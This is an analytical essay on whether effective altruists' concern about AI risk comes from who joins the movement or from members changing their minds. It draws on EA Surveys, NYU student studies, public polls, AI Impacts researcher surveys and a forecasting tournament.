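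Members differ greatly from everyone else on the two scales. Caviola and colleagues compared the students with samples from an earlier study they had done. The table gives the share of each sample that reached a given score on both scales, which run from 1 to 7.

| Score on both scales | Effective altruists (226 people) | Americans in general (534) | Students at NYU (938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 95% | 49% | 51.5% |
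| At least 5 | 81% | 14% | 11.8% |
| At least 6 | 33% | 3% | 1.7% |

The odds of scoring 5 or above on both scales were about 26 times as high among effective altruists as in the general population. If nobody's scores changed after joining, high scorers were about 26 times as likely as others to join and stay. A factor of 4.85 would be enough to raise concern about AI from 10% to 35%. Membership may have raised the scores, but NYU students who already knew of the movement scored no higher than those who didn't, so merely hearing about its ideas does not seem to have much effect.

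Selection this strong could explain the movement's concern about AI only if high scorers were also much more concerned about AI than other people. In a population where 14% of people are high scorers and 10% are concerned, a movement with 81% high scorers would have 35% of its members concerned only if about 42% of high scorers and 5% of everyone else were.

The link at NYU was much weaker. The especially sympathetic students found the argument about AI more plausible than their classmates did, but the gap was only a little over a quarter of a standard deviation (a correlation of 0.08). If plausibility follows a bell curve and the most convinced 10% of students count as concerned, about 15% of a group made up entirely of sympathetic students would be concerned. The correlation was higher (0.20) for the more general argument that threats to human survival deserve priority, and the same calculation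 gives about 26%. Altruism combined with a concern for effectiveness seems to make people more receptive to worries about extinction, but to have much less effect on how they see the worry about AI in particular. These students had read only a few sentences on AI, however, and the full case might divide them more sharply.

Effective altruists who accept long shots also tend to prioritise AI, so a willingness to take long odds might help explain their concern about it. Caviola and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving students three choices between policies, such as saving 1,000 lives for certain or taking a 50% chance of saving 10,000. On average, students picked the option with the higher expected value 1.4 times out of three. Their choices were unrelated to whether they agreed with effective altruism or to any of their answers about existential risk.

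The test was mild because it used an even chance of success, which is hardly a long shot. If the result holds for longer odds, accepting long shots and worrying about AI are linked inside the movement but not outside it. Members may learn there which opinions go together. Or the movement may have drawn in some people through LessWrong who already had both attitudes and others through Giving What We Can who had neither. A survey of all of them would then show a link even though nobody had learned anything.

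AE Studio found that fewer than 15% of either the effective altruists or the alignment researchers had a strong appetite for risk on a standard questionnaire. More than 70% of the two groups combined were extremely patient, meaning they would wait for a larger sum of money instead of taking a smaller one now. Both groups scored higher than the general population on openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion). AE Studio suggests that neuroticism may help draw people to such causes, because people who score high on it are especially alert to bad outcomes.

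The effective altruists scored higher than the alignment researchers on compassion and agreeableness, though the researchers' compassion scores were still high. The researchers put more weight on individual liberty. One commenter on the 2022 survey speculated that people with little experience of suffering find it easier to put the far future first, and the researchers' lower compassion scores loosely fit that idea. But the researchers were also younger and more often male (84%, against 60% of the effective altruists), and the comparison did not adjust for age or gender.

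## Changed membership or changed minds

Effective altruists have become older, less male and less white since the first EA Survey in 2014. If their concern about AI depended on a high share of young white men, it should have fallen as that share shrank.

| Survey | Men | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | no figure | 25 |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 80.5% | 28 |
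| 2022 | 66.2% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 31 |

Concern about AI rose, mostly after 2019. About 45% of respondents put AI at or near the top of their priorities in 2017. Dullaghan's figures imply a share between 44% and 49% in 2019, and by 2024 it was roughly 70%.

In the 2022 survey, men, white respondents and younger respondents leaned more towards longtermist causes, so all three trends in the table should have lowered average concern, but only by a tiny amount. Even with the 0.3-point gap between men and everyone else assumed earlier, a fall of seven percentage points in the share of men lowers the average rating by only about 0.02. Demographic change did not cause the rise in concern, and it probably didn't hide a much larger one.

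The prediction for age is less certain than the other two. The median respondent in 2014 was born around 1989, and the median respondent in 2024 around 1993. If younger members lean towards AI because of when they grew up rather than how old they are, this shift to later birth years would have raised concern slightly. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, because respondents who were born later are also younger.

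The trends also don't address selection by disposition. The survey provides some evidence on this because in both 2022 and 2024 it asked whether members agreed with longtermism, accepted long shots and so on. Average agreement changed by at most about a tenth of a point, and agreement with longtermism fell. Ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security also fell. If longtermists had become a larger share of the movement, all three should have risen, so the recent rise in concern looks specific to AI.

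### Splitting the rise in two

When a group's average changes, part of the change can come from a different mix of members and part from different answers within each kind of member. Let *h* be the share of members who are highly engaged, and let *H* and *L* be the shares of highly engaged and less engaged members who are concerned. Then

share concerned = *h* × *H* + (1 − *h*) × *L*

If *H* and *L* stay the same while *h* grows, the whole change is a composition effect, equal to the change in *h* multiplied by the gap between *H* and *L*. If *h* stays the same, the whole change comes from within the groups. When all three change, the two parts add up exactly to the total if each quantity held fixed is set to its average over the two years.

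Engagement is the strongest predictor of priorities, so it is the best trait for testing how much changes in membership could have shifted them. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents ranked only a longtermist cause highest, compared with 26% of the rest, a gap of 21 points. Moss reported in the comments on *EA Survey* that the highly engaged made up 44% of respondents in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. If the gap was the same throughout, the growth in their share of respondents added about 2.3 points (0.11 × 21) to the overall percentage ranking only a longtermist cause highest between 2019 and 2022.

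There is no 2019 figure on the same measure. The closest comparison starts in 2020 and counts everyone who rated a longtermist cause highest or tied for highest. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* gives 51% for 2020, and the share rose 12.6 points to 63.6% in 2022. In 2020 the share was 58% among the highly engaged and about 43% among the rest. With a 15-point gap and a six-point rise in the highly engaged share of respondents, the composition effect is 0.9 points. Even the larger estimate of 2.3 points would be less than a fifth of the rise.

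Some of the 12.6 points are unrelated to AI. Ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security jumped between 2020 and 2022, and Elsey and Moss suggest that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine may have caused this. But ratings of AI also rose steadily, and Moss noted that they rose among both highly engaged and less engaged members.

Members moving from the less engaged group to the highly engaged group cannot explain why average concern rose in both. Their leaving raises the less engaged group's average only if they are less concerned than that average. Their joining raises the highly engaged group's average only if they are more concerned than that average, which is the higher of the two. So either people at both levels became more concerned, or different people were answering.

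One reader of the 2022 results argued that the engagement scale mostly reflects work for the movement's organisations, so it classes people who care about global health as less engaged even if they are just as committed. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment, but said that other indicators of involvement showed the same pattern. If the reader is partly right, growth in AI safety jobs could have made worried members count as more engaged, and some of the 2.3 points would be a result of concern about AI rather than a cause of it.

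The other 10 to 12 points may not all reflect changed minds, because a split by engagement leaves every other kind of selection in the within-group part. If the highly engaged members who cared most about poverty had left after 2020 and newcomers worried about AI had replaced them, the calculation would show a large rise within the highly engaged group even though nobody in it had changed their mind. Separating changed minds from changed membership requires evidence about individuals.

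### Members who say they changed cause

The 2019 survey asked people whether they had prioritised a different cause when they first became involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said yes. Among those who named their earlier cause, 57% said global poverty and 11% said climate change. When they had to choose one broad area, 54% of those who had switched chose the long-term future. AI was the most common new priority for people who had started with poverty or animal welfare, though most of them switched to other causes.

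In 2019, 40.8% of respondents chose the long-term future as their priority, and 55% of those had changed cause since joining. So about 18% of all respondents had prioritized a long-term cause since they joined, and about 22% had come to their present priority later. Some of the second group may only have moved from one long-term cause to another, such as from AI to pandemics. But 68% of switchers had started with poverty or climate change, so at most 32% of switchers, or 13% of all respondents, could have started with a long-term cause. Support for the long-term future among respondents therefore grew from somewhere between roughly 18% and 32% when they joined to 41% in 2019.

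Respondents had to remember what they thought an average of more than three years earlier. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would hide some changes of mind. The movement also has a standard story, in which newcomers join to relieve poverty and turn to AI later, and members may adjust their accounts of their own histories to fit it.

A bigger problem is that surveys miss people who have left. Suppose 100 people join because of poverty. Thirty become worried about AI and all of them stay, while half of the 70 who still put poverty first drift away. A later survey would find that 30 of the remaining 65, or 46%, have switched, although only 30% of those who joined did. The bias could also run the other way if people who came for AI lost interest in it and left. Highly engaged people were more likely than others to have switched, but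 this could be either because the movement persuades its members or because it mainly keeps those it persuades.

### The same people two years apart

The best evidence that minds changed comes from people who answered the survey more than once. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) used scrambled email addresses to match 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Between the two surveys, 36 of them (19.6%) raised AI to a top or near-top priority, and 7 (3.8%) lowered it out of that range. The net gain was 29 people, or 16 percentage points.

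People do not always answer such questions the same way twice, so some would have crossed the line in each direction by chance. But if each of the 43 changes had been equally likely to go either way, 36 or more would have gone towards AI less than one time in 100,000. A stricter measure gave a weaker result, with 24 people moving AI to the very top and 13 moving it down from there. For global poverty, 17 people moved it out of the top two steps and 9 moved it in, a difference that could easily be chance.

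The match rules out the explanation that different people were answering for those 184, but it does not make them typical. They had kept the same email address, stayed in touch with the movement and filled in the survey again, and members put off by the talk about AI would be less likely to do all three. They may also have been more receptive to the arguments than most outsiders when they joined.

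Hurford and Barnett also compared members by when they had first heard of effective altruism. About half of those who had heard of it by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority in 2017, and support was lower among those who had heard of it later. Hurford and Barnett took this as a sign that longer exposure makes people more favourable to AI. However, early members may have been different from the start, since many came from the rationalist community. When Hurford and Barnett checked global poverty, they found that newcomers were keener on it than veterans in 2017, as the exposure theory predicts, but less keen in 2015. The kind of person who joins varies from year to year, so comparing newcomers with veterans mixes differences in who joined with changes in people's views after joining.

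Readers of the 2022 results suggested that money and institutions may have changed people's minds. One cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of the grants for building up the movement and gave most of them to longtermist work, and was not surprised that a cause with so much support had many adherents. Another mentioned 80,000 Hours, whose job board had filled with AI safety openings. Moss expected extra money to have sharply diminishing returns, and guessed that much of the influence moving people towards longtermist causes came from the support of prominent members, which was partly separate from funding. Either way, people may have been persuaded in good part by who backed the idea, however strong the arguments were.

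### Members who left

Estimates of how many members leave differ widely. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* tried three methods. One compared the number of people who took the 2015 survey with the number in the 2018 survey who said they had joined by 2015. This suggested that about 60% stay for four or five years. Giving What We Can's records, which showed about 5.8% of members stopping each year, implied that 74% remain after five years.

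The third method tracked email addresses. Only 16% of the people who gave an address in 2015 gave the same one in 2017, and 15% did in 2018. If people had kept leaving at the rate the first drop suggests, the 2018 figure would have been much lower, so most of the missing 84% had probably changed address or skipped a survey. Peter Hurford, who wrote up the results, thought the true retention rate was close to 60%.

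Committed members are less likely to leave. *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd, 2020) reviews the estimates then available, which made Todd more optimistic about highly engaged members. *Retention in EA* lists Todd's five-year dropout figures as 10% for people who are highly engaged, enthusiastic and well connected socially, and 30% for engaged people without the social ties. It compares these with figures from other movements, such as a Southern Baptist youth ministry that lost 54% of its most involved members. *Empirical data on value drift* records what happened to one member's acquaintances, roughly half of whom drifted away in five years. Most of those the member talked to had once been confident that they would stay altruistic, and many drifted after starting a job, moving city or having children.

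People who leave because of a new baby aren't necessarily less worried about AI than those who stay. Even if less engaged members leave more often, that alone wouldn't change average concern much. If half the members are highly engaged, and 10% of them and 30% of the others leave over five years, the highly engaged share rises from 50% to 56%. Given the 21-point gap in concern between the two groups in 2022, that would raise the average by 1.3 points.

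Todd's dropout figures also include only people who had both stopped engaging with the community and given up the work. They leave out someone who stops going to meetings but still runs malaria programmes, even though her departure changes the movement's average concern about AI.

Surveys of people who left would answer the question, but almost nobody has managed one. Hurford noted that leavers are by definition hard to contact and mentioned an inconclusive attempt by the London group. A commenter pointed out that the London group's focus groups were made up of people who still came to events.

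The evidence from members who remain is mixed. In the 2019 survey, differing cause preferences were the second most common reason people gave for a decline in their interest in the movement over the past year. In later surveys, members who gave AI higher priority were more satisfied with the community. But in the 2024 survey, people's stated likelihood of being involved in three years varied little with how they rated AI. This is some evidence that the movement will not lose many AI sceptics in the near future, though the survey missed sceptics who had already left.

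### How much selection the rise would need

The odds formula given earlier can be used to test whether departures alone explain the rise since 2019. Assume that 47% of members initially put AI at or near the top, 60% of all members stayed, and nobody joined or changed their mind. To reach 70%, the movement would have to keep 89% of its concerned members and only 34% of the others. The retention estimates show no sign of a difference that large.

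New members alone could not easily have produced the increase either. If half the 2024 respondents had joined since 2019, and 47% of the other half still put AI at or near the top, 93% of the newcomers would have had to do the same.

Selective retention and selective recruitment together could explain the trend with weaker assumptions than either would need alone. If concerned members were 1.7 times as likely to stay as others, the share among the stayers would rise from 47% to 60%. With newcomers at 80%, the average would then be 70%. These assumptions are strong but not absurd, especially since newcomers may have become worried about AI from the news before they joined. The trend alone therefore doesn't rule out that selection explains the whole change. The matched respondents are evidence against this, because their views shifted substantially while they were members, but there were few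 of them and their answers stop in 2017.

The most recent part of the rise is the hardest to interpret because the sample shrank by about two fifths between 2022 and 2024. If the people who dropped out were mostly unconcerned about AI, the average would have gone up without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 3,000 people rated AI in 2022, with 60% putting it at or near the top, and 1,850 rated it in 2024, with 70% doing so. For lost respondents alone to explain that increase, 72% of the concerned and 46% of the unconcerned would have had to answer again.

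The survey's analysts can check whether the membership changed or members changed their minds. To answer a question about politics, they matched 2022 respondents to 2024 respondents by email address or account. They found about 730 of roughly 3,200, four times as many people as in the 2015–2017 match. The left's share of respondents had dropped, but the analysts saw no sign that left-wing people were leaving disproportionately. More than a quarter of the left-wing respondents they could trace now called themselves centre-left, so much of the decline came from people describing themselves differently. They could use the same match to see how many of the 730 changed their rating of AI, and whether those who disappeared had rated it lower in 2022.

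## How members compare with the public and with AI researchers

If being young, male and technically trained made people worry about AI, outsiders with the same traits would worry about it too. Comparing members with outsiders also avoids a problem with tracking the movement over time, because outsiders can't drop out of it. The general public includes many people with each of these traits. AI researchers are technically trained and mostly men, and their reasons for choosing the field usually have little to do with charity.

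### Worry about AI and belief in catastrophe

Pollsters often ask about AI in general terms, so someone who fears for her job or the next election will give a worried answer even if she has never thought about extinction. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared American adults with AI experts, using surveys from 2024. The adults were more negative than the experts on two questions that did not mention catastrophe. Of the adults, 51% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. When asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 17% of the adults expected it to be positive, compared with 56% of the experts.

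In Pulse, a recurring poll of American adults, Rethink Priorities asks a similarly broad question about how much people worry about AI's impact on their own lives and on society. The second wave surveyed about 5,600 people between February and April 2025. The analysts weighted the answers by age, sex, income, race, education, region and party to match the population, which they cannot do for effective altruists. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults, Rethink Priorities asked separately about worry over AI's negative effects and about extinction within 10 and 50 years.

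When pollsters do ask about catastrophe, many people say one is likely. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% answered somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

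According to Longterm Wiki, 43% of Americans in a mid-2025 YouGov poll worried that AI could contribute to human extinction. Taken literally, the two polls would mean that more people think AI will probably destroy humanity than worry that it might. Opinion may have changed in the months between them, but the discrepancy is probably due to the difference in wording between "worried" and "likely".

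Americans probably also hold this belief less firmly than the 53% figure suggests. According to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company caused alarm in 2026 by putting the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at better than one in ten. YouGov set no time limit, but most people would call a one-in-ten chance unlikely. Taken at face value, the poll therefore implies that the average American is more pessimistic than a researcher whose warning made international news. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

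These figures show that many ordinary people, like effective altruists, say they believe AI is dangerous. Far fewer members of the public treat this as a reason to change career or redirect their donations, so effective altruists differ from them more in the priority they give AI than in their beliefs about the danger.

### The gender gap outside the movement

Men in effective altruism have given AI risk somewhat more priority than women have, or about the same, whereas women outside the movement worry more than men, at least about AI in general.

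Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada for a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. They found that women were more sceptical of AI on average. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* reports that differences in attitudes to risk, and in exposure to it, help explain the gap. Northeastern University (2026) reports that women were more sceptical of AI at work only when its economic effects were uncertain. Much of the gap in that study therefore concerns who might lose from uncertain changes to jobs, and it is weak evidence about who believes AI could cause human extinction.

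In Rethink Priorities' early polls, which dealt more directly with AI risk, women were more supportive than men of regulating AI and pausing its development, and more inclined to expect harm from it.

Pew Research Center (2025) reports that male AI experts were also more optimistic about AI than female ones. A blog summary, mr-branding's *AI Nation Divided* (2025), gives the figures as 53% of men and 30% of women, but it is unclear from the summary whether they describe experts or the public. They almost certainly describe experts, since only 17% of the public expected a positive effect. They would also average to the 47% of experts who were more excited than concerned if about three quarters of the experts surveyed were men.

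The same reweighting as before gives a rough estimate of how the movement's surplus of men should affect its views. If men were 23 points more optimistic about AI than women, as among the experts, a group with the movement's share of men would be about four points more optimistic than one with equal numbers of men and women (0.188 × 23). This effect is small and in the opposite direction from the critics' prediction.

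Age doesn't support the critics' argument either. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, cites a 2024 survey in which younger people were more likely than older people to trust AI. If youth by itself produced worry, younger people would trust it less. But this is weak evidence about belief in catastrophe, because a person can trust a chatbot with her homework and still fear what its successors might do.

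The gender gap in AI use also varies with what people worry about. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), men led women by 5.3 percentage points overall in frequent personal use of generative AI, and the gap narrowed in older age groups. The gap was 9.3 points among people concerned about AI's environmental impact and 16.8 among those concerned about its effect on mental health. Worried women seem to avoid AI more than equally worried men do. Perhaps this is part of why a movement that encourages worried people to work on AI attracts more men, though the study measured use of AI, not careers in it.

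Attitudes to risk seem to relate to views of AI in opposite ways inside and outside the movement. Members who accept long shots tend to rate AI higher as a cause, whereas in the North American study women were both more cautious than men and more sceptical of AI. These findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of risk. Members who accept long shots are willing to spend money on work that will probably fail, while cautious people outside the movement dislike having an untried technology tested on their livelihoods. Caution could therefore go with more concern about AI among the public and less concern among effective altruists.

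### The white male effect

Psychologists have long found that white men tend to rate many hazards as less risky than women and members of ethnic minorities do, a pattern called the white male effect. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed that it arises because people tend to credit or dismiss reports of danger depending on whether the reports threaten their own group. On this account, the white men who dismiss a risk are mainly those with hierarchical and individualist values, and they do so when someone attacks an activity that matters to their standing. A factory owner, for example, might dismiss reports that his industry poisons rivers because they threaten his standing.

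Scientists, like white men, tend to play down technological risks, according to Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks*. One explanation is that both groups are being rational. Nuclear power, for example, has directly caused far fewer deaths than coal power, yet many people fear nuclear power and hardly anyone fears coal power. The article argues that this is only part of the reason.

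Effective altruists are unusually concerned about AI, even though the white male effect, in its simple form, predicts that a movement so white, male and scientifically trained would be unusually relaxed about it. If the effect applies to AI, something else about the members must outweigh it.

But Kahan and colleagues' explanation does not clearly predict low concern in this group. Few effective altruists place themselves on the political right, so few are likely to have the hierarchical outlook that the theory requires. A warning about AI also doesn't threaten a programmer's standing the way a warning about rivers threatens the factory owner's, because it makes the programmer's field the most important in the world, which was Matthews's complaint in 2015. In a community where most people accept the danger, dismissing it may also hurt a member's standing more than accepting it would. The same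 psychology could therefore make white men unconcerned in one setting and very concerned in another.

The theory is too flexible to be a good test of why members worry, but the observed pattern is more useful. Being white and male does not generally make people more alarmed about hazards, so the critics cannot assume that it makes members more alarmed about AI.

### A group selected by profession

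AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Most are demographically similar to the typical effective altruist critics describe, and the group is even more heavily male, with men making up roughly nine in ten of those invited in 2023. They joined a profession instead of a moral movement, so they are the best available test of the idea that male technical people are prone to fear AI.

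Grace and her colleagues ask respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Portfolio, reports that the latest survey ran in December 2024, the month the EA Survey opened, and was published in September 2026.

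| Survey | Researchers analysed | Median risk estimate | Mean risk estimate | Machines have an even chance of doing every task better by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

AI Impacts shows each respondent only one of several wordings of the risk question, so the estimates come from smaller numbers of people, only 149 in 2022. The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024 overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median from one to the next. The mean rose by only two points. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and in 2024, 51% did across all wordings.

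The change in the forecast date is larger, and it happened while concern was rising among effective altruists. AI researchers and effective altruists saw the same new AI systems. It is hard to attribute all of the rise in concern to the movement's own recruitment or discussions when AI researchers in general were also coming to expect powerful AI sooner.

AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously but give it less priority than effective altruists do. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In 2023, 54% thought that making advanced AI do what people actually want was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not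 generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

Another survey found even less sign of this priority. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. The share was about the same in universities and industry. A larger group worried about controlling future AI but did not describe this as an existential risk, so 3% understates the share who worry about losing control. As Portfolio points out, a researcher can also think extinction is possible while worrying more about other problems.

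In a more recent poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Most still thought the main dangers came from what people might do with AI. With such a small sample, the 30.4% figure could easily be nine points too high or too low.

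Half of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance at 10% or more, while some effective altruists think a 1% chance is enough to make AI a priority. Most of the researchers seem to lack the movement's way of setting priorities, or confidence that their own work would reduce the danger. Of those surveyed, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, but 34% wanted AI to develop faster and 34% wanted it to develop slower.

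### Who answers the researchers' survey

The comparison depends on how well the survey's respondents represent AI researchers. Grace and her colleagues wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024, and 2,052 people (10%) replied, compared with 15% in 2023. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. If researchers who worry about extinction were much more likely to reply, the survey would overstate concern among AI researchers, as the EA Survey may overstate it among effective altruists.

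Some people declined to take AI Impacts' surveys because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who were not answering to say why. Only 12 did, and two of them said that one reason was to prevent harm they expected such research to cause.

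AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which deals mainly with the 2023 survey, presents Grace's case against serious bias. She is defending her own work, but gives enough detail for readers to check much of the argument.

The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. Of the people who opened the survey and saw questions, about 15% left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and found no systematic difference in response.

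The most informative test compares respondents by how much they said they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. The 5% median was therefore not the result of AI safety enthusiasts responding in large numbers.

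Grace's test is better evidence against bias than it is evidence about AI. A researcher who has never thought about machines smarter than people, and has a few seconds to estimate the chance that they end humanity, may write 5% because it sounds small but respectable. Grace acknowledges that in an earlier experiment with a different group, first mentioning rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, lowered estimates nearly a million-fold. She doubts that this explains her results, since someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

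In the 2023 survey, women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who responded expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Women were about 10% of the researchers invited, so they would have made up about 6.6% of respondents. Even if their views differed from men's by 20 percentage points on some question, their underrepresentation would have changed the result by less than one point. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and they gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. Without that bias, the survey would have shown slightly more concern.

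The opinions of people who didn't reply are unknown, but the odds formula used earlier for the EA Survey shows how different response rates would affect the result. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave a risk estimate of at least 10%. If researchers with such estimates were twice as likely to answer as others, the true share was 34%. If they were three times as likely, it was 26%. For the true share to be 10%, about half of the researchers with such estimates and only one in twenty of the others would have had to answer. It's hard to see how a vague invitation could have produced such a large difference in response rates.

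### Where the comparison fails

An event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can distort such answers when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a version of AI Impacts' question, asked before the event began. The median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Self-selection was probably not the only cause of the difference, because the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

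Fairly weak selection would still have been enough to produce the audience's estimates. Suppose the audience came from a population with the same opinions as the researchers of 2024, of whom 26% gave at least 25%. At least half the audience gave 40% or more, so people with estimates that high would have had to be at least 2.8 times as likely as others to attend. This is less than the factor of 4.85 that would explain effective altruists' concern by selection alone, and publicity for a single evening would be enough to produce it, without years of shared reading.

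Grace's vague invitations protect her survey against that problem but not against selection into the profession. People who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to study it than people who think it is overrated, and those who expect it to transform the world for the better have even more reason. That may be why Pew's experts were so much more optimistic than the public. People who dread AI may choose another career, though some may enter the field to make it safer, as the effective altruism movement has encouraged its members to do. Nobody knows whether these pressures make researchers more or less concerned than their demographics alone would.

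Portfolio also reports that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and those companies have been publishing less. Their staff know the newest systems best and also have the largest financial stake in them, so underrepresenting them could bias the result in either direction.

By 2024 the researchers had also had years to hear the movement's arguments, so the two groups are not fully separate. Earlier surveys make this less worrying. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, though far fewer researchers would have heard those arguments in 2016. But a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues found 2% on a similar question, so even the typical researcher's answer depends on who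 asks and how.

### Which demographic explanations survive

The simplest explanation, that men are more prone than women to fear AI, does not fit the public or the experts. Rethink Priorities' early polls, which covered extinction as well as harm, found no tendency for men to be more concerned. This counts against the possibility that men outside the movement worry less about jobs and privacy but more about extinction. The claim that white people are more prone to fear AI also fits poorly, because research on risk usually finds that white people are less worried.

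Youth is harder to rule out as an explanation for effective altruists' concern about AI risk. Young people's greater trust in AI does not show how they judge the chance of a catastrophe, and young effective altruists leaned towards longtermist causes in 2022. A young person who expects to live until 2080 also has more to lose from a disaster in 2060. But youth alone could not plausibly account for the concern, since few of the world's hundreds of millions of people in their twenties make AI risk their first priority.

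The evidence supports only a weaker version of the idea that technical training explains concern about AI risk. AI researchers, including those who have hardly thought about the question, give risk estimates that most people in the movement would think more than high enough to act on. People who understand the technology do not reject the possibility of disaster. But training does not seem to make them rank it above misinformation, and NYU students who studied science or engineering found the argument about AI no more plausible than other students did.

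Youth and technical training may matter mainly when combined with values the comparison groups don't share, because a young programmer who wants above all to do the most good can move into AI safety more easily than an equally worried 50-year-old nurse. Surveys that compare men with women, or researchers with everyone else, would miss this because each trait would have little effect on its own. To detect it, pollsters would have to give the same arguments to altruists of every age and profession who had never heard of effective altruism, and see whether the young programmers were the ones who changed their plans.

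## Tests on people who did not choose to join

If the arguments about AI risk are strong, they should also persuade people who never sought them out. The cleanest test would give the arguments to one random sample of the public and unrelated reading to another, then compare the two groups a year later. The closest studies fall short of this. In two of them, small groups of forecasters took part for months, and in the others, hundreds of ordinary people took part for a few minutes.

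### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts on AI, biological threats, climate change or nuclear war. The institute published the results in 2023.

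In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains how his team recruited the experts. They wrote to people in academic labs, industry and think tanks, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. Karger calls the group a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the subject.

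The organisers also advertised on the EA Forum, with a recommendation from William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts are therefore a poor sample of people who had not chosen to join the movement, much worse than the superforecasters.

Attendance at a meetup could account for much or none of the AI experts' concern. Their final median risk estimate was 3%. Suppose 42 out of 100 of them had been to a meetup. If all 42 gave more than 3%, then 50 of the other 58 gave 3% or less, and the median of those 58 would be about the 29th lowest estimate of the hundred, which could be far below 3%. If the 42 were spread evenly across the range, leaving them out would not change the median.

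The institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses on short-range questions, payable in 2024 and 2030. It could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the superforecasters and the experts will say, without seeing their answers, and score higher the closer they come. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-range questions as people rewarded for accuracy, and better than people with no incentive. The institute also gave cash to the forecasters whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful, so participants had a reason to persuade others as well as to be right.

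Participants first made their forecasts in private, then worked in teams on an online platform, revising their numbers and writing out their reasons. "Extinction" meant the world's population falling below 5,000. The table gives median estimates of the chance that AI causes this by 2100.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Private forecast at the start | 0.5% | 6% |
| Forecast at the end | 0.38% | 3% |

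Over four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. All of the narrowing came from the experts, who became less worried. The superforecasters' median also fell slightly, which on its own would have widened the gap.

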